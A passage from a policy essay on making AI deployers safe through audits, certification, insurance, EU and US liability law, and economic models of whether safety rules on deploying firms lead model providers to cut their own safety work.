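The audits with the most political backing will cover companies further up the supply chain, not deployers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported this deadline this month, along with a 31 January 2027 due date for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies may therefore have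 to choose auditors before they know which standards the auditors will apply.

If the audits lead to better models, every deploying firm benefits a little. But the Accord doesn't cover Snap, Replit, the maker of the talking bear or the software firm with the refund tool.

### Whether certified firms have fewer accidents

A low accident rate among certified firms wouldn't prove that certification works, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose 50 careful firms have one accident a year each and 50 careless firms have three. If 40 of the careful firms and 10 of the careless ones get certificates, the certified firms average 1.4 accidents a year, 46% fewer than the average of 2.6 among the others, even though certification prevented none.

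There are no good studies yet of what standards add for AI agents, but researchers have studied their effect on workplace injuries. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't mainly about safety, so injuries are a hard test of the standard.

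A later study by Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel examined OHSAS 18001, a management standard that does concern safety at work. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to certify, and that injuries and illnesses fell by about a fifth after certification. So both explanations seem to be partly true, at least for this standard.

The cleanest evidence comes from California, where the state safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so careful employers couldn't opt in. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, and found that inspection cut injury rates by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, which gave them much more power than a certifier whose client can go elsewhere next year.

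These results give some reason to hope that outside checks on AI will help, but workplace safety is only loosely comparable. Inspectors know what a safe ladder looks like, and employers have to record injuries. There is no comparable list of safe practices for an AI agent that handles refunds, and firms rarely have to record its mistakes. AIUC could produce better evidence by testing applicants in random order and comparing the accidents of firms it had certified with those of firms still waiting.

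A certificate that identified careful firms without changing how any firm behaved would still help a travel agency choose a supplier. It would also make the industry safer if enough customers moved to the certified firms.

### The insurer as inspector

Insurers pay for their customers' accidents, so they have a reason to check how careful those customers are. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. AIUC wants to do something similar for AI agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can require safety steps as a condition of cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the cost and availability of AIUC's insurance depend on its audits. AIUC claims that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager.

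Suppose a software firm has a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that costs £1 million. The expected loss is £20,000, and an insurer might charge £30,000. If better controls halve the risk and the insurer can see this, the premium could fall to £15,000, so the firm would gain if the controls cost less than £15,000 a year. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges them all the same. A firm with full cover then has less reason to spend on safety than it had without insurance.

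The insurer therefore has to inspect, which costs money. It might spend £5,000 inspecting a firm that pays £30,000 a year in premiums, but not a travel agency that pays £500. The agency instead fills in a form about whether it tests its AI systems, and an optimistic owner may tick yes without adequate testing. Close attention from insurers goes to the customers who can pay for it, as do visits from AI providers' engineers.

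Automatic monitoring could make inspection cheaper. Harbor, a start-up, combines insurance with live measurement of AI agents' risk, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*. That might suit small firms if the software can spot a wrong refund without access to the agency's terms. This seems doubtful for the same reasons as with a provider's filters.

Insurers also lack the kind of claims data they use to price car insurance. They have seen few claims over AI agents, and a new model can make past claims a poor guide to future ones. If many customers rent the same model, one fault could cause claims from all of them at once. An insurer can protect itself by setting low coverage limits, charging more or refusing cover.

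### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers have started to refuse to cover AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. This insurance mostly covers injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A traveller's claim for money lost through bad advice would more often fall under professional liability insurance, where Berkley's exclusion could apply.

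Before these exclusions, many policies didn't mention AI, so a firm could argue that its ordinary policy covered a chatbot's mistakes. A firm whose policy now excludes them has to negotiate the exclusion away or buy separate cover. Either way, an underwriter is likely to ask for test results, permission limits, logs and a plan for incidents. A firm that has done the five safety tasks has most of these on file, but one that hasn't may get only a small extension to an existing policy, or no cover at all. Specialist policies for large companies already cost six figures a year for €15 million or more of cover.

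Most businesses can deploy an AI agent without insuring it, since the law seldom requires insurance. A travel agency, for example, can switch on a chatbot without telling its insurer, and may not notice that its policy excludes the chatbot until it makes a claim. Its customers can then recover only what the agency itself can pay. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, concludes from AIUC's growth that "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one," but this is true mainly of firms whose biggest customers demand proof of insurance, such as some software firms.

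## Whether liability reaches firms with few assets and little expertise

A travel agency without insurance may still have to compensate the customers its AI assistant harms. The argument for relying on liability is that nobody has to decide in advance what each firm should do. A firm that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whether that is a better model, a narrower product or a few days of an expert's time.

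Suppose an assistant's wrong answers cost an agency's customers £20,000 a year. Replacing the open text box with buttons costs £500 a year and halves the losses. Hiring a specialist for a few days a year costs £3,000 and halves what is left. An agency that repays every loss does both, spending £3,500 to save £15,000. If only one customer in ten gets the money back, the agency still adds the buttons, which save it £1,000 in repayments, but it doesn't hire the specialist, who would save it only £500.

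The threat therefore works only as far as the law covers the loss, victims claim for it and the firm can pay.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties and fines but gives injured customers no right to damages. Most of its duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. The travel agency's booking assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk.

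According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, a firm that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions that come with it
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any data it controls and feeds in is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk
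- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them

The rule on competence comes closest to requiring a safety engineer, though a firm can organise its oversight as it likes. The system provider must do most of the testing. The provider is the company that develops a system (or has one developed) and sells it under its own name, which is usually the software firm, even if it rents its model.

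A deployer can become a system provider without noticing. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A four-person recruiting firm that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably changed the chatbot's purpose in this way. The firm then has to manage risks, write technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act, which is difficult for a business with no engineers.

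The chatbot's maker must help the recruiter by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker could do this in a single sentence, and the recruiter would then have to meet all the duties without its help.

A software firm that builds a CV sorter on a rented model is better off. The firm and the model provider must agree in writing on what information and technical access the firm will get, and the provider can't opt out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for breaking either of these rules on cooperation.

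Teichmann argues that responsibility should follow control, but control is often split. For example, a recruiter using a chatbot to assess CVs decides what the chatbot is for but has no influence over how well it judges them. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The July amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the CV sorter, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most transparency duties have applied since August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

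The delay could encourage firms to launch high-risk systems before the duties take effect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will cover high-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A software firm that launches its CV sorter in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a rival launching in January 2028 must meet.

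In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive, with separate rules on compensation for harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act can't replace liability rules, though, because its fines go to the state and not to the person harmed, such as a rejected applicant.

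### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will give victims a stronger claim. It makes software a product, even when customers use it online, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects whether or not they were careless. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products that reached the market before then stay under the old 1985 law.

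The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and many of the mistakes that AI assistants make aren't among them:

| What happens | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A booking assistant wrongly refuses a €400 refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A CV sorter rejects people because of their age | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
| An assistant leaks a customer's passport scan | No, because a privacy breach alone doesn't count |
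| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, if a defect caused it |

Victims in the first four rows may have claims under other laws, such as contract, discrimination or data protection law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a recent example of a financial loss that falls outside the directive. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

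It is also unclear how courts will treat bad advice. The directive covers software but not information, so a chatbot's maker could argue that a dangerous answer is more like a mistake in an e-book than a fault in a machine. A claimant would reply that the software produced the answer and is supposed to produce safe ones. If the courts side with the makers, people harmed by chatbot conversations will get much less from the directive than the table indicates.

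Where the directive does apply, a firm's lack of expertise does not excuse it. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available, but not because the firm itself lacked that knowledge. A start-up without a safety engineer therefore has to meet the same standard as a large bank. Warnings don't make a defective product safe either, so Snap's warning to users, "sorry in advance!", would have been a weak defence.

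A manufacturer also stays liable for defects caused by software updates within its control, including updates it lets another company supply. If a provider's model update makes a product dangerous, the software firm that agreed to receive such updates can be liable for a fault it didn't introduce, so it has good reason to retest the product when the model changes.

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions.

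A business that wrote no software can still be liable, because a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product counts as a manufacturer. An agency in Dublin that puts its own brand on a bought-in assistant could therefore face the same claims as the software firm that built it, even though the agency controls only a settings page.

### Chatbot and software cases in North America

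The best-known case about a company's chatbot involved less than C$1,000. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay, pointing to the correct policy elsewhere on its website, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

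In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of what it told customers. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But the reasoning would also apply to a chatbot that runs on a rented language model.

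Moffatt had kept a screenshot and spent more than a year pursuing the money. Few people would do that for a few hundred dollars, and many wouldn't know the chatbot had been wrong. Liability for such small losses is therefore weak even when the company could easily pay.

Group claims can help by combining many small losses. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recruitment software screened him out of jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the same judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If courts accept the agency theory, a software firm could owe damages to people who were never its customers.

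American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025 and let product liability claims go ahead. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so there was no verdict. Character Technologies had built its own models, but a firm that offers a similar chatbot on a rented model could face the same kind of claim.

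Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the safest assumption for an American firm is that negligence law requires it to take reasonable care. That law protects people mainly from physical injury and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer, for example, Ramakrishnan writes that nobody may be liable under existing negligence law, even if the developer was careless. Moffatt could recover a financial loss because Canadian law recognises a claim for careless misstatements to customers.

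States have begun to rule out some defences. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. A travel agency in California therefore can't argue that its chatbot was responsible, as Air Canada suggested of its own, but a customer still has to establish a claim against the agency.

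### What providers' contracts leave with the customer

If a deploying firm pays for a fault in its rented model, the standard contracts make it difficult to recover the money from the model provider. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement generally limited the provider's liability to what the customer had paid it in the previous twelve months. Both also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits.

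Suppose a software firm pays a provider $100,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs the firm $1 million in compensation. Even if the firm proves that the provider broke the contract, it would usually recover no more than a year's fees, or $100,000. A travel agency that pays $2,000 a year could recover only $2,000. The limit depends on how much the customer uses the model, which may have little to do with how much harm a fault can cause.

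The same contracts make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits its purpose, including whether a person should review it. Both providers promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as copyright, but not against other claims, such as one from a passenger who missed a flight because of a wrong answer. OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from the applications they build.

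A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the customer controls the model's instructions and permissions, and the provider can't know whether it will be used to write poems or approve loans. Unlimited liability could also lead the provider to raise prices for everyone or refuse small customers. But accepting responsibility for mistakes doesn't help a firm prevent them if it can't evaluate the model's output. A travel agency will probably accept the provider's standard terms, though a large bank can negotiate better ones.

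### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a firm may take too little care, because it can lose no more than its assets, however large the damages.

A firm with $2 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm creates an expected harm of $500,000 a year. But the firm can't pay more than $2 million, so its expected payment is only $20,000 a year.

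Suppose a $100,000 precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $250,000 of expected harm, 2.5 times its cost. But the firm's expected payment would fall by only $10,000, so on purely financial grounds it would not take the precaution.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | What the precaution saves the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
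| $50 million or more | $500,000 | $250,000 |

The firm needs $20 million in assets to break even on the precaution. Doubling the damages for an accident wouldn't change this, because a firm with less can't pay even the current damages.

The problem is worse for precautions that limit the size of an accident. Suppose the firm could spend $100,000 to delete old passport scans, which would reduce the harm of a leak from $50 million to $25 million. This also prevents $250,000 of expected harm, but it saves the firm nothing, since a leak of either size would bankrupt it. Spending limits for agents and strict rules on stored data are often precautions of this kind.

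The calculation leaves out some things that owners care about. If the firm's future profits are worth another $8 million, bankruptcy costs the owners $10 million and the precaution is worth $50,000 to them, which is still not enough to justify it. Founders may also care about their reputations or not want to hurt anyone. But a company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

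Even a firm with substantial assets may turn down the precaution if it underestimates its risk. A firm with $50 million in assets would buy the precaution if it knew the risk was 1%. If it thinks the risk is 0.1%, it expects the precaution to save only $25,000 and turns it down. To estimate the risk properly, it may need the expert it is deciding whether to hire.

### Whether liability discourages testing

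Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, which applies to companies that can pay damages. The threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Society depends heavily on those developers to discover such risks, because the risks are new and poorly understood. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some ways makes matters worse, so government bodies or neutral outside experts should check developers' work before harm occurs.

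A deploying firm can face the same incentive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a fault that will cost customers $1 million. If the firm doesn't test for it, claimants can prove carelessness only 30% of the time, so the firm expects to pay $30,000. A $10,000 test would find the fault if it exists. But if the firm finds it and launches anyway, the test report will help every claimant win.

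If the fault costs $50,000 to fix, the firm tests. The test and the 10% chance of a repair cost it $15,000 on average, half of the $30,000 it would expect to pay without testing. If fixing the fault means a delay that costs $400,000, testing and fixing cost $50,000 on average, so the firm saves money by not testing. The public would still gain from the test, because it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. In this example, the firm avoids testing whenever a fix would cost more than $200,000.

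A firm racing a rival is more likely to be in that position because a delay hurts it more. Utah's use of employees' warnings in its suit against Snap could also lead other companies to put less in writing.

However, the argument seems weaker for most deploying firms than for frontier developers. Outsiders can often find a product's faults by using it, as journalists did with My AI and PIRG did with Kumma, so a firm can't count on remaining ignorant. Many of the faults are also already well known. If a court decides that any reasonable firm would have tested its refund tool, the lack of a test report becomes evidence of carelessness. The untested firm in the example would then expect to pay the full $100,000, so testing would be cheaper even with the expensive fix.

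Liability without fault has a similar effect, because a manufacturer pays for a defect even if it didn't know about it. Records can still help a claimant prove the defect existed. The European Parliament and Council tried to stop firms from hiding such records by letting courts presume a defect when a firm withholds them, but a firm that never ran a test has no results to withhold.

The objection is strongest when only the firm can see the fault, such as an agent's access to a payment system, and when people don't yet agree on what reasonable testing involves, as is the case with many of the newest agents.

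### Compulsory insurance

If the firm with $2 million in assets had to carry insurance for the full $50 million, its victims could recover their losses. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $500,000 a year, or $250,000 if the firm took the precaution. The firm would then spend $100,000 on the precaution to save $250,000 in premiums. Cover for much less than $50 million would also help, since the precaution is worth its cost once the firm and its insurer together stand to lose more than $20 million.

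All this requires the insurer to check that the precaution is in place, which is expensive for small customers. Many small firms also couldn't afford the premium. If an assistant earns its maker $300,000 a year, that can't cover a $250,000 premium and a $100,000 precaution. The firm should withdraw the assistant if its harm to everyone else exceeds its value to the firm and its customers. But an insurer with few past claims to judge from may overestimate the risk and push a safe product off the market.

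Evidence from the oil industry suggests that requiring firms to carry insurance can work. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to have insurance or a similar guarantee, which reduced the liability they could escape through bankruptcy. Environmental outcomes among small producers improved substantially, and much of the production moved to larger companies with better records. However, regulators can usually count leaking wells, and they know far more about them than about faulty AI agents.

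### Claims against the model provider

Making the model provider liable too could also protect victims when the deploying firm can't pay. Under the EU directive, a company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a victim can claim the full amount from either. A rented model would probably count as a component, although no court has confirmed this. The provider can't use its contract with the deploying firm to limit what it owes the victim.

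In the $50 million example, a provider that had to pay whatever the firm couldn't would face $48 million of the loss, or $480,000 a year on average. The $100,000 precaution would save it $240,000, so it would have good reason to insist on the precaution, or even pay for it, despite the risk of losing a customer.

But the provider is liable only if its model was defective and made the product defective. If the model correctly passes on a refund request and the software firm's tool pays the wrong person, the victim can claim only from companies responsible for the tool. The provider can also avoid liability if the defect in its model comes from the design of the finished product or the software firm's instructions. Shared liability is therefore least useful against the faults that a deploying firm's own safety engineer would look for.

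Making providers liable for those faults too would close the gap, but they would have to inspect thousands of products or charge every customer for the average risk. With an average charge, careful firms would subsidize careless ones, and a firm would save nothing by testing.

A firm that has compensated a victim can seek recourse, which means trying to recover the money from another company that is liable for the same damage. This gives a model provider a financial reason to fix its model even if victims always sue the company that deployed it. Recourse can't help the victims of a bankrupt firm, because the firm has to pay them before it can recover anything.

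The directive also lets manufacturers agree not to seek recourse from small software makers whose software they use as a component. A large model provider doesn't qualify for this exception. National law determines whether the provider's usual liability cap of twelve months' fees would limit a recourse claim, and the first cases may take years. Until then, a small software firm in the EU has to plan for the possibility of paying a victim in full for a fault in the provider's model and recovering only a year's fees.

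## Whether rules on deploying firms alone can lower safety

If the law holds only deploying firms responsible for the safety of AI products, model providers may do less safety work themselves. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant has to do a final inspection.

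Diners are worse off only if the suppliers cut back by more than the restaurants add. Two economic models differ on whether this can happen with AI. Both include safety floors, minimum levels of safety required by law. A floor can apply to the provider's model, to the finished product or to both.

### One provider and one firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a model provider and a firm that adapts its model. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose:

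1. The regulator announces any floors.
2. The provider and the firm agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider brings the model to a safety level g.
4. The firm brings the finished product to a level s, which can't be lower than g.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to s, and they share it.

Their payoffs are:

Provider: δrs − c₀g²

Firm: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set each company's cost of safety work. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can also withdraw, which leaves both with nothing.

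Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies share the revenue equally, whatever rules apply. The firm gains 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, but each addition costs more than the last, so it stops at 0.25. It adds this much regardless of how much the provider has supplied. The provider faces the same calculation and also supplies 0.25. The product's total safety is therefore 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a profit of 0.1875.

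### A floor below the current level

Now suppose the regulator requires the firm's product to reach 0.4 and requires nothing of the provider. The product is already at 0.5, so the rule might seem to have no effect.

Without the rule, a provider that supplied no safety would earn only 0.125, because the firm would still add just 0.25. With the rule, the firm has to raise the product's safety to 0.4 by itself. The provider then earns 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops its safety work. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the firm's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

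A provider that supplies nothing earns half the floor, so it gains from stopping once the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.5 or more can't leave the product less safe than it was. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety, and the reduction is largest, at almost a quarter, just above 0.375. The firm stays in the market throughout this range because it still makes a small profit.

The range also depends on how the companies share the revenue. By the same formulas, the range starts at 0.45 if the provider takes 20% of the revenue and at about 0.30 if the provider takes 80%. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists in every game with these squared costs, as long as neither company takes all the revenue.

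A regulator could set such a floor by accident if it started from what careful firms already do and lowered the requirement slightly so that no firm would struggle to comply.

In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, the published version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that weak floors can still lower safety whenever the companies would have invested in both without rules. Weak floors can also lower safety when the companies bargain over their shares after learning the rule but before investing, though in simulations of this case only a narrow set of floors did so, and the reductions were modest. They stress that they prove what can happen and don't measure the effects of any existing law.

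### Floors on both companies

Even a low floor on the provider can prevent the fall. With the firm's floor at 0.4, a provider floor of 0.12 is enough. If the provider supplied only 0.12, it would earn 0.2 − 0.0144 = 0.1856, which is less than it would earn by going back to supplying 0.25.

Higher floors on both companies can improve on the outcome without rules. The formulas give these results:

| Floors | Provider supplies | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit | Joint profit |
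|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Firm 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Firm 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Provider 0.25, firm 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2375 | 0.1775 | 0.415 |
| Provider 0.3, firm 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

A floor of 0.6 on the firm alone makes the product just as safe as combining it with a floor of 0.25 or 0.3 on the provider. But when only the firm has a floor, the provider supplies just enough to keep the firm from walking away, and the firm makes no profit. Adding a floor of 0.25 on the provider raises joint profit to 0.415, though the firm still earns slightly less than it did without rules. With a provider floor of 0.3, both companies are better off than they were without rules.

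The provider and the firm can't reach that last outcome by promising each other to do more. Once the provider has supplied 0.3, the firm earns 0.21 if it keeps its promise but 0.2125 if it adds only its usual 0.25. The provider would then earn 0.185, less than if it had never made the extra effort. The rule makes both promises believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

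The firm's share of the gains matters for small deploying firms. In this example, a floor on the firm alone lowers the firm's profit whenever it has any effect, even when it makes the product safer. The provider earns more than it would without rules, unless the floor is above about 1.78.

### A model in which safety does not fall

Tsoy, whose model has one provider and several competing firms, finds that a floor on the firms never lowers safety. In the earlier example, each firm wanted safety equivalent to 2,000 of its own training examples. The provider had supplied the equivalent of 1,000, so each firm added the other 1,000. Floors would have these effects:

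- A floor of 1,500 on the firms changes nothing, because they already exceed it.
- A floor of 2,500 on the firms makes each of them add 1,500 examples, and the provider does no less than before.
- A floor on the provider that doubles its examples leaves the products exactly as safe, because each firm adds 682 fewer.

The last rule is still useful because it saves the firms money. Tsoy finds that when firms do some of the safety work themselves, a moderate safety floor on the provider raises the industry's total profit. A very strict floor on either the provider or the firms reduces profits, and could lead firms to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market.

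The models therefore differ on weak floors for deploying firms. In both, a floor set above the finished product's current safety level makes the product safer if the companies stay in the market, and a floor on the provider alone does not make the product less safe. Both also assume that the regulator can enforce its rules.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Tsoy attributes the difference to the squared costs in the other model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Neither paper tests these assumptions separately. The explanation below is an inference from the two papers' formulas.

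In Tsoy's model, firms add more safety when the provider supplies less, so they reach the same target with or without a rule. A floor below that target gives the provider no new reason to cut back. In the other model, a firm without a rule adds 0.25 whatever it receives. The floor gives the provider a new guarantee that the firm will add more if safety would otherwise fall below the floor.

This difference removes the problem only while firms are doing some of the safety work. If the provider already supplies more safety than the firms' target, the firms add none. A safety floor for the firms then guarantees that they will replace part of what the provider withdraws, so a provider with a fixed share of revenue could still gain by cutting back.

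In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it bargains over the fee. The firms know how much safety work remains and will pay less for an AI model that needs more of it. If the provider invests less, it therefore bears part of the firms' extra costs, whereas it would bear none of them if the fee were a fixed share of revenue.

Changing the fee alone removes the fall in safety, even with squared costs and only one firm. Suppose the companies agree on a flat fee after the provider has done its safety work, and the fee gives the provider half of the revenue left after the firm pays for its own safety work. The firm keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5. The provider still supplies 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75.

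With a floor of 0.6, this provider has no incentive to stop contributing. If it supplied nothing, the firm would have 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 left after its safety work, and the provider would get 0.12, less than the 0.1875 it earns by continuing. For a given effort by the provider, a floor can only reduce the amount the two companies share, so the provider can't gain by making the floor bind.

Competition is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. The number of rivals changes how much safety Tsoy's firms want, but each firm still makes up the difference between its target and what the provider supplies. Safety also doesn't fall in the flat-fee example, which has no rivals.

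In Tsoy's main model, the deploying firms pay for accidents. In the other model, a less safe product earns less, and both companies lose revenue. An extension of Tsoy's model moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, but safety and profits stay the same because the provider raises its fees to cover the expected cost. This suggests that who pays for accidents doesn't explain the disagreement either, at least among firms that can pay. If a firm is judgment-proof, moving liability to the provider creates a cost that nobody was paying before.

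New liability for the provider has a less certain effect. It increases safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable, so all the companies have less reason to invest in it.

### Rules that cover only some customers

A real provider sells the same model to many firms, and a rule may cover only some of them. Neither paper covers this case, but the one-firm game can be extended to it. Suppose a provider serves many firms like the one above, and its safety costs grow with the number of firms, so it still supplies 0.25 without rules.

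If the provider cuts back, it loses revenue from every firm that has no floor to meet. With a floor of 0.4, it gains from cutting back only if the rule covers more than 80% of its customers, and with a floor of 0.45, that threshold falls to 40%.

A rule can also make products it doesn't cover less safe. If half the customers have to meet a safety floor of 0.45, the provider halves its own contribution to 0.125. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in the covered products and to 0.375 in the others. A regulator that inspected only the covered products would miss most of the harm.

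Rules on high-risk uses probably cover a small part of what a large provider sells. They also don't cover the provider's own chatbot, where a less safe model would hurt its business. A provider therefore seems unlikely to make a whole model less safe because recruiters or hospitals have new duties. It might more plausibly cut work that only those customers need, such as testing the model on medical records or documenting how it ranks job applicants.

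A deploying firm could find it hard to make up for this kind of cut by the provider. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. It can check the summaries against clinical practice and have people review them, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the AI model. In both economic models, the firm can replace the provider's safety work with its own, at some cost. If it can't do so in practice, a cut by the provider could do more harm than either economic model predicts.

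### What usage fees imply

Providers mostly charge by use, which resembles parts of both models. If safer products attract more customers, a fee per token works much like a share of revenue. The provider earns more when the firm sells more, and its fee doesn't fall when the firm hires a tester. It may even profit from the firm's safety work, since a firm that uses a rented model to write and mark test conversations pays for those tokens too. The provider is therefore less likely to bear the cost of cutting back, as in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

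However, a provider usually announces a model's price when the model is ready, after most of the safety work is done. A customer can then compare the model with others and refuse to pay as much for one that needs more testing. This order of events is closer to Tsoy's.

The comparison protects customers only if they can measure the difference. Pogorelec's figures suggest that many can't, and a small firm with no safety engineer is even less able to. Such a firm may benefit from the demands of larger customers if those customers buy the same model, but not if they negotiate safeguards only for themselves.

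Long contracts weaken the protection further. If a firm has agreed prices for several years, the provider can do less safety work on the next model without immediately lowering its fee. Safety therefore seems most likely to fall where a rule covers most buyers of a specialised service, those buyers have long contracts, and few of them can test what they receive.

### How researchers could settle it

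It would be most useful to observe how firms respond when the underlying AI model becomes safer. Under Tsoy's assumptions, they cut their own safety work until the product is only as safe as before, while in the other theoretical model they do as much safety work as they did before. Researchers could give comparable firms versions of an AI model with stronger or weaker safeguards, in a test environment, and record how many hours the firms spend on testing and how often the finished products fail.

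If providers lower their prices when new rules increase their customers' testing costs, they are bearing part of those costs. Researchers would need to see large customers' contracts to check this, because public price lists don't include discounts.

A rule that applied only to deploying firms in one sector would allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare the safety of finished products in that sector with those in a similar sector, before and after the rule, and record what the model provider tests and documents for each sector. They should start before the rule is announced, since a provider could cut back on testing and documentation once it learns what its customers will have to do. The EU's AI Act won't provide a clean test because it also imposes duties on model providers.

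The amount deploying firms spend on safety is also a poor way to judge a rule. In the example with a floor of 0.4, the firm adds 60% more safety than before (0.4 instead of 0.25), but the product becomes less safe.

### Rules for firms that modify models

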